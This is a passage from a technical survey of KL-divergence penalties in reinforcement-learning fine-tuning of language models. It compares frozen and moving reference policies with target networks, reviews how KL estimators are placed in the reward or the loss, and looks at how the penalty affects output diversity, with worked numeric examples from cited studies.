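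The Bayesian interpretation separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. In the example, a program could reach the same posterior without training by sampling replies from the reference policy and keeping each with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the reply. The kept replies would be in the ratio 3 to 1. Nothing comparable is possible for BYOL, because a constant output minimizes its loss.

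### The two devices, part by part

| | Target network or stop-gradient in BYOL and SimSiam | KL penalty to a frozen reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the copy supplies | The target that the trained network must match | The point from which the penalty measures distance; the reward comes from elsewhere |
| Whether the copy moves | Yes: slowly in BYOL, with every update in SimSiam | No |
| What blocking its gradient accomplishes | It removes the part of the update that would change the target to fit the prediction | Nothing |
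| Whether the optimum changes | No; a constant output still has the lowest loss | Yes, from the highest-reward responses to π\* |
| Type of protection | Dynamics-based | Objective-based |

A frozen reference policy has no trainable parameters, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. The reference policy's term in the gradient of the penalty is therefore also zero, and blocking the gradient through it has no effect. In SimSiam, blocking the corresponding term for the target can reverse the direction of the update.

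SimSiam's arrangement also wouldn't work as a penalty. If the reference policy were always a gradient-blocked copy of the current policy, the divergence would be zero at every step. Zero is its minimum, so its gradient would also be zero and the penalty would have no effect. A target, though, can be useful even if it comes from the current weights, as SimSiam's does.

### A lagging copy as target and as penalty in Q-learning

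Q-learning offers a direct comparison of these two uses of an older copy. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Target Networks*, proposed using the lagging copy in a penalty instead, which they call functional regularization. Write Q for the current estimate of future reward, Q̄ for the lagging one, and γ for the discount factor. The losses for one transition from situation s to s′ (leaving out the choice of action) are

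target network: ½ [r + γ Q̄(s′) − Q(s)]²

functional regularization: ½ [r + γ stopgrad(Q(s′)) − Q(s)]² + (κ/2) [Q(s) − Q̄(s)]².

Functional regularization computes the target with the current weights and blocks the gradient through it. The lagging copy of the network appears only in the penalty, whose strength κ can be chosen freely.

For linear estimates, the two gradients are nearly the same. Each is the ordinary gradient without a lagging copy, plus a term that depends on the gap between the current and lagging weights. A target network therefore acts partly as a hidden penalty. But the strength of this penalty is γ, which is part of the problem definition. The penalty can also have the wrong sign and push the weights away from the lagging copy.

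In a later version of the paper, Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, prove that a target network can make training diverge when it would otherwise converge. Their two-state environment is small enough to show this by hand. It has no rewards, so the correct estimates are zero. Each state leads to the other with probability 0.95 and back to itself with probability 0.05, and γ is 0.995. Suppose the network's estimate is w for the first state and −1.2w for the second, all the data come from the first state, and training runs to convergence before each new copy. With a target network, the next value of w is

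0.995 × (0.05 − 0.95 × 1.2) = −1.085

times the last one. Functional regularization with κ = 0.995 multiplies w by 0.323 instead.

| | Start | After 1 copy | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | 1 | −1.085 | 1.176 | −1.276 |
| Functional regularization | 1 | 0.323 | 0.104 | 0.034 |

Training without any lagging copy also converges to zero here if the steps are small enough. A target network that copies at every step is the same as having none, so the problem is the long wait between copies. This is consistent with Fellows and colleagues, who found that target networks help when the interval is well tuned. Piché and colleagues note that neither functional regularization nor target networks guarantee convergence in general.

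Piché and colleagues also compared the penalty with a target network in Four Rooms, a small grid world. The methods did about equally well when the agent mostly followed its own estimates, but the target network did much worse when at least half of the agent's actions were random. Replacing the target network with the penalty improved DQN, the standard deep Q-learning algorithm, on all six Atari games they tested. On Qbert, the average score rose from 7,321 to 10,118. Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, improved on four games and scored lower on two, while the more elaborate Rainbow improved on two, tied on three and scored lower on one. They tuned κ for the penalty and kept the usual settings for the rest, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning.

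In both methods the copy eventually matches the network, so neither changes the solution when training converges. A frozen copy would change it. If the copy in the two-state example stayed at w = 1, functional regularization would settle at 0.323 instead of zero. Piché and colleagues note that their method is similar in spirit to KL penalties on policies. A frozen reference policy is like the frozen copy in this example, so the penalty keeps pulling the policy toward the reference throughout training.

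### Where stop-gradient matters in the penalty

Stop-gradient does have a job in a KL penalty, but it applies to the estimate of the divergence rather than to the reference policy. Training programs usually compute this estimate with one of two formulas. Writing w for π_ref(y)/π(y),

K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w.

Both have the right average. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample and, unlike K1, is never negative. A programmer can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. The difference matters because the gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

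∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)].

The gradient of the expected KL estimate, E[k(y)], has two parts. E[∇k(y)] reflects how the estimate changes for a given response y, and E[k(y) ∇log π(y)] reflects how the policy π's choice of responses changes. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first part, because automatic differentiation cannot follow the gradient through sampling. Subtracting it from the reward gives only the second, because the program then treats the estimate as a constant.

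With K1 in the loss, the expected gradient is Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇Σ_y π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The program still reports a KL divergence and adds a penalty to the loss, but on average the penalty doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference. With K1 in the reward, the expected gradient is exactly the gradient of the KL penalty.

GRPO uses K3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), an average over the reference policy's responses. The penalty in the objective is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round.)

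In the two-answer example, suppose the policy has moved from 50/50 to 90 percent A. The table gives the expected gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive number means the penalty pulls the policy back towards 50/50.

| Estimate and place | Expected pull towards the reference policy |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 (correct) |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 |
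| K3 in the loss | 0.400 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. If the reference is split 50/50 between A and B and the policy chooses A 90 percent of the time, K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B, so the penalty takes more reward from B, which the policy already chooses too rarely. K1 is negative for B, so subtracting it raises B's reward, as a penalty for moving away from 50/50 should.

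Tang and Munos describe a fix that adds stopgrad(−log w) · log π(y) to the loss, which gives the correct expected gradient. K2 = ½(log w)² is biased as an estimate of the KL, but differentiating it also gives the correct expected gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses a stop-gradient to combine K3's value with K2's gradient. Both uses of stop-gradient make the update follow the gradient of the intended objective, whereas in SimSiam stop-gradient makes the update depart from it.

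### A different optimum for K3 in the loss

Using the forward KL also changes the policy that training leads to. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They confirmed in small simulations that training with K3 in the loss converges to this policy instead of π\*. For the two answers at 50/50, the formulas give quite different results when β is small:

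| β | Share of B with the reverse KL | Share of B with the forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.5% |

As β decreases, the policy's probability of giving the worse answer shrinks exponentially in 1/β under the reverse KL, but only roughly in proportion to β under the forward KL. The same β can therefore have very different effects in two training programs that use different KLs.

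This protection is accidental, because the term w − 1 in K3 averages to zero and is there only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show that multiplying this term by any constant leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but scales the penalty in the loss by that constant. If the constant is zero, K3 becomes K1 and the penalty disappears.

The formula for the forward KL is exact when an answer is a single choice. In a long response, each token affects the ones after it, but programs usually compute the loss one token at a time. Tang and Munos point out that this ignores each token's effect on later divergences, so the updates don't follow the gradient of the divergence between whole responses, whether forward or reverse.

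### What happened in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1, and updated each model only on responses from its current version.

With K1 in the loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at most values for Llama. When training stayed stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected, since the term's expected gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest the instability comes from the noise the term still adds. With K3 in the reward, accuracy fell partly or completely in both models at every β they tried. They attribute this to bias and high variance in the gradient, and the reversed sign in the two-answer example shows how harmful that bias can be.

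Training was stable with K3 in the loss and with K1 in the reward, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05 its average relative advantage was:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Putting the same KL estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, even for K3. In shorter runs with Qwen, this did better than using K3 only in the loss, which is good evidence that the problem came from the gradient and not from K3 itself.

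The reason for K1's advantage is less clear. Shah and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, stayed lower with K1 in the reward, while the forward KL stayed lower with K3 in the loss. Both findings agree with the two optima above, but they say the findings don't directly explain the difference in accuracy. A correct penalty isn't always better than none. Accuracy fell as β rose, and another model, Qwen3-4B, did best with no penalty when trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code.

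Results from other kinds of training partly agree. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares K1, K2 and K3 in models that generate text by gradually filling in masked words. In one run, the estimated divergence became strongly negative while the gradients grew out of control. This must have been the K1 run, since only K1 can be negative. Training with K2 was stable. But for long reasoning, Zhang and Ba recommend a token-by-token penalty in the loss, with a corrected gradient. They argue that a penalty on the whole response penalizes every token for all later divergence. Their method uses a moving reference policy, so its results don't show which form is better with a frozen one.

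Shah and colleagues also trained models on responses from versions that were several updates old, a common way to speed up large runs. No combination of KL estimator and placement gives an unbiased gradient in this setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable in cases where it broke down without a penalty. In the runs on number puzzles, β was only 0.005. If a right and a wrong answer start out equally likely, the wrong one has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ at the reverse-KL optimum for that β, so the penalty hardly changes which answer is best. It probably helped by making updates steadier, which is closer to what a target network does in Q-learning.

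## What changes when the reference policy is allowed to move

The optimal policy π\* is the reference policy reweighted by reward, so updating the reference during training also changes the policy that training leads to. Some programs use hard resets, which periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. Others make the reference an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy, much as BYOL does with its target network. Developers usually update the reference because a frozen one penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones. However, the penalty then no longer limits the policy's total distance from the original model.

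### Ten rounds at β = 1

Suppose a program trains until the policy reaches its optimum, makes that policy the new reference, and starts again with the same reward. If π₀ is the original model, the first round ends at a policy π₁ proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). The second round starts from π₁, so

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ exp(2r/β),

and after n rounds

π_n ∝ π₀ exp(n r/β).

A single round with the coefficient β/n has the same optimum. In the 50/50 example, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.7:

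| Rounds at β = 1 | Share of A | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.005 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00003 | 0.693 |

Ten rounds at β = 1, with the reference reset after each, end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. The penalty limits the change in each round, but the resets let those changes add up. This may not show in a training log that records only the divergence from the latest reference. That divergence shrinks to almost nothing, while the divergence from the original model approaches ln 2, the most it can be here. Measuring the total divergence requires keeping a copy of the original model.

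A developer who plans a fixed number of resets can compensate with a larger β, since ten rounds at β = 10 give A the same 73.1 percent share as one round at β = 1. If the resets continue indefinitely, A's share approaches 100 percent for any β. The original model still has some influence, because a response it could never produce stays at zero probability and two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio. In practice, most rounds end before the policy reaches its optimum, so the policy drifts less with each reset than the formula suggests.

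### The same steps as mirror descent

Policy mirror descent, an established optimization method, takes these steps. Xu, Lu and colleagues describe each step in a 2026 analysis as finding the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for distance from the previous policy. The solution is the previous policy times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In mirror descent, 1/β acts as a step size. A large β makes the steps small, but they still lead towards the highest-reward responses. With repeated resets, β therefore determines how fast training approaches the optimum of the reward alone, whereas with a frozen reference it determines where training ends.

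Xu and colleagues studied the version of mirror descent that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Lambert lists K2 among the recipes with no KL penalty and no reference policy. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because mirror descent measures distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses and so needs no copy of the original model.

The exact method trains the logarithm of π(y)/π_t(y), where π_t is the previous policy, towards (r(y) − β log Z)/β. The normalizing term β log Z is hard to estimate from a few samples, and Kimi's version replaces it with the average reward. Xu and colleagues show that this substitution adds a second penalty, based on the χ² divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are). As a result, the updates are less aggressive and less sensitive to small samples.

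In the two-answer example, which starts at 50/50, the exact step with β = 1 takes A to 73.1 percent, and Kimi's step takes it to 71.4 percent. With β = 0.1, the exact step leaves B with 0.0045 percent, while Kimi's leaves it with 0.33 percent, about 70 times as much. The formula for n rounds therefore only roughly describes Kimi's version, although Kimi's steps also favor A every time.

### A reference that follows the policy

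Zhang and Ba analyze a reference that moves a little at a time. With plain gradient steps, their updates are

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α(g_t − β∇KL_t)

θ̄_{t+1} = η θ̄_t + (1 − η) θ_t.

Here α is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient of the reward, and θ̄ stands for the averaged weights, which define the reference policy. The coefficient η has the same role as τ in BYOL.

The penalty depends on the lag δ = θ − θ̄. While the lag is small, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, with gradient Fδ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Each eigenvector of F is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue λ is large if a small step in that direction changes the output probabilities a lot.

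Along one such direction, the lag follows

δ_{t+1} = (η − αβλ) δ_t + αg.

With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, each step multiplies the old lag by 0.98 and adds a new push, so the lag grows smoothly to a steady value. If αβλ is 1.5, the multiplier is −0.51, and the lag overshoots in alternate directions before settling. If αβλ is 2.1, the multiplier is −1.11 and the swings grow. Training is stable in this sense as long as

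αβλ_max < 1 + η,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The limit is 2 for a frozen reference and 1.99 for η = 0.99, so a slowly moving reference leaves almost as much room for a large β or a high learning rate.

If the reward gradient stays constant, the lag settles at

δ\* = αg / (1 − η + αβλ).

Zhang and Ba derive this lag and the size of the resulting penalty. The speed of training takes one further step, which is not in their paper. Substituting δ\* into the update for θ gives

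movement per step = αg − αβλδ\* = αg × (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ).

Without a penalty, the policy would move by αg. The penalty toward the moving reference therefore multiplies this movement by (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ). With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the factor is 0.01/0.02, so the policy moves at half speed.

The next table compares the distance covered when the reward gradient is constant. Distances are measured in unpenalized steps, αβλ is 0.01, and the policy and reference start equal.

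| Steps | No penalty | Moving reference, η = 0.99 | Frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 72 | 63 |
| 500 | 500 | 275 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 525 | 100 |

Over the first hundred steps, the moving reference restrains the policy almost as much as the frozen one. After that, the frozen reference holds the policy at a distance of about 100, while the moving reference lets it keep moving at half speed.

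### Where training comes to rest

Real reward gradients usually weaken as the policy improves, and training may eventually come to rest. Once the policy stops changing, a moving average with any η below 1 catches up with it, like the lagging copies in Q-learning. The lag is then zero, so the gradient of the penalty is also zero, with or without the quadratic approximation. The policy can stay where it is only if the reward gradient is zero too, which is the same condition as in training without a penalty.

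Only a frozen reference (η = 1) changes where training settles. In the two-answer example, the penalty stops the log-odds of A from rising more than 1/β above the reference policy's log-odds. If the reference is frozen at 50/50, this limit is fixed. If it instead follows the policy, the limit rises too, and the policy drifts towards always answering A.

With a moving reference, the penalty therefore only slows a collapse of outputs during training, whereas a frozen reference would have made that collapse suboptimal under the objective. This protection is also weaker than the stop-gradient in SimSiam, which can reverse an update that would have shrunk the representation. In the steady state, a moving reference multiplies the speed of a change by a factor that is always between 0 and 1, so it slows the change without reversing it.

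The slowing is uneven, though, which may be useful. With η = 0.99, a direction with αβλ = 0.0001 runs at 99 percent of full speed and one with αβλ = 0.1 runs at 9 percent. The penalty mostly restrains the changes that alter the outputs most. When αβλ is much larger than 1 − η, the movement per step is close to

(1 − η) g / (βλ).

Dividing the gradient by λ in this way gives the natural gradient, the direction that raises the reward fastest for a given small change in KL. Mirror descent with small steps moves in the same direction, so moving the reference gradually toward the policy has a similar effect to resetting it often.

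These speeds hold only if the policy stays close to its average and the reward gradient and Fisher matrix change little while the lag settles. With a multiplier of 0.98, the lag takes about 34 steps to close half the gap to its steady value. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps. Zhang and Ba trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight, so putting their learning rate into the formula would not give the actual slowdown.

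### What the EMA reference did for accuracy

Zhang and Ba first tested their method on mathematics. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 40,000 problems with known answers. Average accuracy on six test sets was 43.0 percent before this training, 50.3 percent after ordinary GRPO and 52.8 percent after their version. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GRPO reached 50.8 percent and their version 53.9 percent.

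Their full method changes both the reference and the KL estimator. The estimator, Top-k KL, computes the contribution of the k most likely next tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a sample. The abstract attributes the OlympiadBench gain to both changes, while the discussion of results attributes it to the EMA reference. The mathematics results therefore don't show how much each change contributed.

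A second experiment separates them. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, and tested it on seven sets of questions. The table gives the average score across all seven and the scores on three of them. Natural Questions contains general questions, while HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require the model to combine several facts.

| Training | Average of seven | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
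|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| GRPO | 31.2% | 42.1% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| GRPO with EMA reference | 34.8% | 46.8% | 34.5% | 27.7% |
| EMA reference and Top-k forward KL | 42.3% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 40.5% |

The EMA reference accounts for 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained on average, about a third. It accounts for more than half of the gain on each of the three sets of general questions, but less than a third on each of the four sets that require several facts, including almost none on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the overall gain therefore comes from a better estimate of the divergence, which a program could also use with a frozen reference.

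Zhang and Ba compared moving and frozen references using the new estimator. The best setting, η = 0.99 with the average updated every ten rounds of training, outperformed a frozen reference. At that setting, the average reflects roughly the last thousand rounds. Small differences between variants deserve some caution, because Zhang and Ba report 44.1 percent for the full method on HotpotQA in the abstract on the conference website, but 45.8 percent in the longer paper.

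The EMA reference also improved Pass@16 in mathematics, the chance that at least one of sixteen sampled answers is right. Reinforcement learning often makes single answers more accurate while Pass@16 stagnates or falls, because the samples become too similar. Zhang and Ba conclude that the moving reference can reduce this problem. By the resting-point argument, the moving reference still allows outputs to collapse completely in the long run, but their runs were finite, and a policy that changes more evenly may keep useful alternatives for longer.

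They also needed a small positive β when training all of a model's weights, because training broke down without it. If the reference moves, the penalty can help only by steadying the updates, since it doesn't change where training would converge.

All these runs used questions with known answers, so they are good evidence about accuracy and stability, but they don't test whether a moving reference protects against a reward that a collapsed policy could maximize.

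### Other schedules for moving the copy

Earlier methods moved the reference at very different speeds. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) used a moving average when training Google's Gemma models on human preferences. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced TR-DPO, which applies either moving averages or hard resets to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used hard resets to prolong the training of a reasoning model at NVIDIA. Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2023) moves the policy instead of the reference.

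| Method | What moves | When | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA reference (Zhang and Ba) | Reference, 1% of the way to the policy | Every 10 rounds | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| WARP | Reference, 1% of the way | Every step | Reward at a given KL from the starting model |
| TR-DPO, soft | Reference, 60% or 80% of the way | Every step | Preferences and quality ratings from GPT-4 |
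| TR-DPO, hard | Reference, all the way | Every 512 or 32 steps | The same |
| NVIDIA's resets | Reference, all the way; the optimizer also restarts | When test scores fall or stall | Accuracy, program tests and puzzle scores |
| Elastic Reset | Policy, back to its own average; the average, back to the starting model | At intervals | Reward and drift from the starting model |

### Moving the reference in DPO

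DPO's loss for one pair of responses is −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The margin m is how much training has raised the log-odds of the better response over the worse one, relative to the reference. The gradient is proportional to σ(−βm), so a pair has less influence as its margin grows. With β = 0.05 and a margin of 60, this factor is 0.047. A hard reset returns the margin to zero and the factor to 0.5, which makes the pair about ten times as influential as before. A soft update of 60 percent at every step keeps the margin small, so a pair hardly ever loses much influence, even after the policy has learned it.

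Gorbatovski and colleagues report that updating the reference policy reduces overoptimization, contrary to what one might expect. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to text outside the dataset. They suggest that this shift is hard to undo once the margins are large, because the loss is nearly flat there, and that updating the reference restores the loss's curvature. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while both kinds of reference update lowered it.

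The results on real text are favorable but uneven. With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2 percent with DPO to 27.3 percent with soft updates and 27.7 percent with hard resets. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from another group's paper, whose setup they reproduced. In direct comparisons on dialogue and summarization, using three sizes of the older Pythia models, hard resets beat DPO in five of six cases, while soft updates beat it in only three.

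Gorbatovski and colleagues also measured the distance from the original model, which few of these comparisons do. At small distances, DPO and TR-DPO had similar quality ratings. At larger distances, DPO deteriorated earlier, while TR-DPO moved further away and reached a higher peak. This is evidence against treating distance from the starting model as harmful in itself. But the ratings came from GPT-4 and covered only 150 prompts. DPO also learns from a fixed dataset, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning writes new responses every round and can find flaws in the reward that don't appear in any dataset pair.

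### Going back to the starting model

WARP uses a moving reference but also returns part of the way to its starting point. Each round trains several policies separately, each with its own moving average as the reference. Ramé and colleagues describe the effect of the average as automatic annealing, in which the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model at first and then gradually lets it move further away. This matches the table of distances above, where the two references differ little for the first hundred steps.

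WARP then combines the weights of the trained policies and moves the merged weights part of the way back to the model that the round started from. The next round starts from the result. Ramé and colleagues report higher reward at the same KL from the original model. The procedure restores some of the restraint lost by letting the reference move, so its success is little evidence of how well a moving reference works alone. The procedure also requires several training runs per round.

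In Zhang and Ba's search experiment, WARP averaged 10.6 percent, far below plain GRPO. They attribute this to WARP applying its penalty to whole responses, because a moving reference with a token-by-token penalty did better than GRPO. But in Shah and colleagues' runs with a frozen reference, the whole-response penalty did best.

Elastic Reset returns to the start more abruptly. It resets the policy to its moving average, which has drifted less, and resets the average to the original model. Zhang and Ba point out that the average never serves as the reference policy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tests a related moving-average method by Noukhovitch and colleagues. The "alignment tax" is the loss of earlier abilities, such as translation and reading comprehension, during training on human preferences. The method reduced this loss but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights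 of the models before and after training gave a better compromise between reward and earlier abilities than nearly all the alternatives.

### Resets in long training runs

Liu and colleagues reset the reference because they found that the KL term can dominate the loss in a long run, so that the policy hardly improves. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science questions, puzzles and instruction following, in eight successive runs. When they extended the first run, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. They then reset the reference and the optimizer but kept the other settings, and scores improved again.

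That comparison is the cleanest in the report, but it resets the optimizer state along with the reference. An optimizer such as Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and clearing those could help by itself. Later resets often coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per problem. Liu and colleagues ran no experiment that reset only the reference.

Their β was 0.0001, so the resets probably didn't help by changing the optimal policy. In the two-answer example, with a frozen reference and this β, the optimal policy would give B a probability of only about 0.005 percent, even under the forward KL, whose gradient K3 gives when used in the loss.

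Even a penalty this weak can disturb individual updates. K3 contains the ratio π_ref/π. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it one in a million, that ratio is 100,000. After multiplication by β, this one token adds about 10 to the penalty, ten times the reward for a correct answer. Such tokens are rare, but they become more common as the policy moves away from an old reference, and Liu and colleagues saw sudden spikes in the divergence. A reset brings every ratio back to 1, so in their runs it may have worked mainly by making the updates steadier.

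## How much output diversity the penalty preserves

The optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy could produce, but that probability can be as small as one in a trillion. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out a collapse of outputs, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the nonzero probabilities that it does. How much diversity survives in practice depends on β, on the differences in reward, and on the reference policy's probabilities. A training run can also end with less diversity than the optimal policy has.

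### Finding routes through a graph

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random graph of 100 nodes. The prompt names a source and a target, and the model writes out the nodes in between. They first trained a base model with supervised learning on ten random routes per pair, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for valid routes and 0 for invalid ones. They measured diversity within a prompt by drawing 100 samples for the same source and target and counting the distinct valid routes.

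Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training pairs reached 100 percent, but the number of routes kept falling until the model produced only one per pair. Accuracy on new pairs also declined as diversity disappeared. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but made more mistakes on the training pairs, and a larger coefficient strengthened both effects. The penalty also limited how far accuracy on new pairs could rise.

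Wang and colleagues prove that at any resting point of penalized training, each possible next node k either has zero probability or has a probability proportional to

q_base(k) exp(p(k)/β),

where q_base(k) is the base model's probability for the node and p(k) is the chance that choosing it leads to a valid route. Suppose the base model gives two valid nodes 60 and 30 percent and an invalid node 10 percent, and both valid nodes always lead to the target. With β at 0.5, the resting probabilities are 65.7, 32.8 and 1.5 percent. The two valid nodes keep their ratio of 2 to 1, and the remaining 1.5 percent is the cost in accuracy.

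The penalty also limits how often the trained model selects a valid node that the base model rarely selected. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why other studies disagree about the penalty. The penalty preserves useful variety when the base model is capable but hinders training when the base model is weak.

In the example, lowering β to 0.1 reduces the invalid node's share to about 0.0005 percent and leaves the ratio at 2 to 1. By this formula, a weak penalty should preserve variety among valid routes while leaving almost no probability on invalid nodes, yet in the experiment weaker penalties preserved less variety. The zero in the theorem may partly explain this, because a policy never samples a node with zero probability and so never receives an update that would bring it back.

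### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models better but less varied, including a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. They ask whether the penalized objective has a diverse solution at all, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization. From the formula for the optimal policy π\*, the log-odds between two responses are:

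log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward response about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this β as a commonly used value.

A policy can be this concentrated and still have full support, which only requires every probability to be above zero. With the same gap, the worse response would appear about once in four samples at β = 0.1, but in practice it would never appear at β = 0.001. A gap of 0.1 can also be very small on a reward model's scale. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, training raised the average reward from 10.9 to 15.6.

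When the reference policy prefers the response with the lower reward, β determines which response is more likely under the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1, in which the reference policy finds the first response about 6.7 times as likely as the second. The two are equally likely at the optimum only if β is 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. At β = 0.01, the second is about ten billion times as likely as the first. With many good responses, no single β is likely to give them all equal probability.

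### A 60/40 population

The same formula turns a modest majority into near unanimity. Reward models trained on human preferences usually set the difference between two rewards to the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If p(y) is the share of people who prefer answer y, the optimal policy is

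π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β).

With a reference policy split 50/50, the shares are:

| β | Odds of A over B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The reward model in this example is perfectly accurate about what people prefer. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the split in the population, but at the smaller values that most recipes use, the minority's answer almost disappears. A better reward model would not fix this, because the exponent 1/β amplifies any majority at those values.

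### Equal rewards

For mathematics and code, every correct response usually earns the same reward. The reward term in the formula is then zero, so two correct responses keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize that weakening the penalty therefore does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

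The optimum can preserve the reference policy's ratio between two kinds of correct solution and still produce the rarer kind more often. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem with algebra 45 percent of the time and with geometry 5 percent of the time, and fails the other half of the time. With a small β, the optimum is 90 percent algebra and 10 percent geometry. Geometry is still nine times rarer than algebra, but twice as common as before. The chance of seeing at least one geometric solution in sixteen samples rises from 56 to 81 percent.

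GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so they compare the optimum with an even spread over good responses. A 90/10 split is poor by that standard, but it exactly preserves the mix of methods the model had before training. If a trained policy uses geometry in only one of a thousand correct solutions, the optimum cannot explain that drop in geometry.

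### Replacing the reverse KL

*SAGE* (2026) lists attempts to keep more variety by removing the penalty, reducing it gradually, or replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL or another f-divergence (a family that includes both). According to *SAGE*, these changes can improve pass@k, which generalizes Pass@16 to k samples for the same prompt. But they often make training less stable, which leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single sample.

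An f-divergence averages some convex function f of the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference policy's responses. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives

r(y) − β f′(u) = λ,

where λ is the same for every response. The ratio u therefore depends only on the reward, and two responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio under any smooth, strictly convex f. Replacing the divergence cannot make the optimum favor geometry over algebra in the example.

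The direction of the KL matters when rewards differ, because at small β the forward KL leaves the worse response with far more probability than the reverse KL does. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that direction matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, which holds for equally rewarded answers but understates the effect on slightly worse ones. If a new divergence improves variety among equally correct answers, it probably does so by changing how training proceeds.

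### Raising the reward of rare good answers

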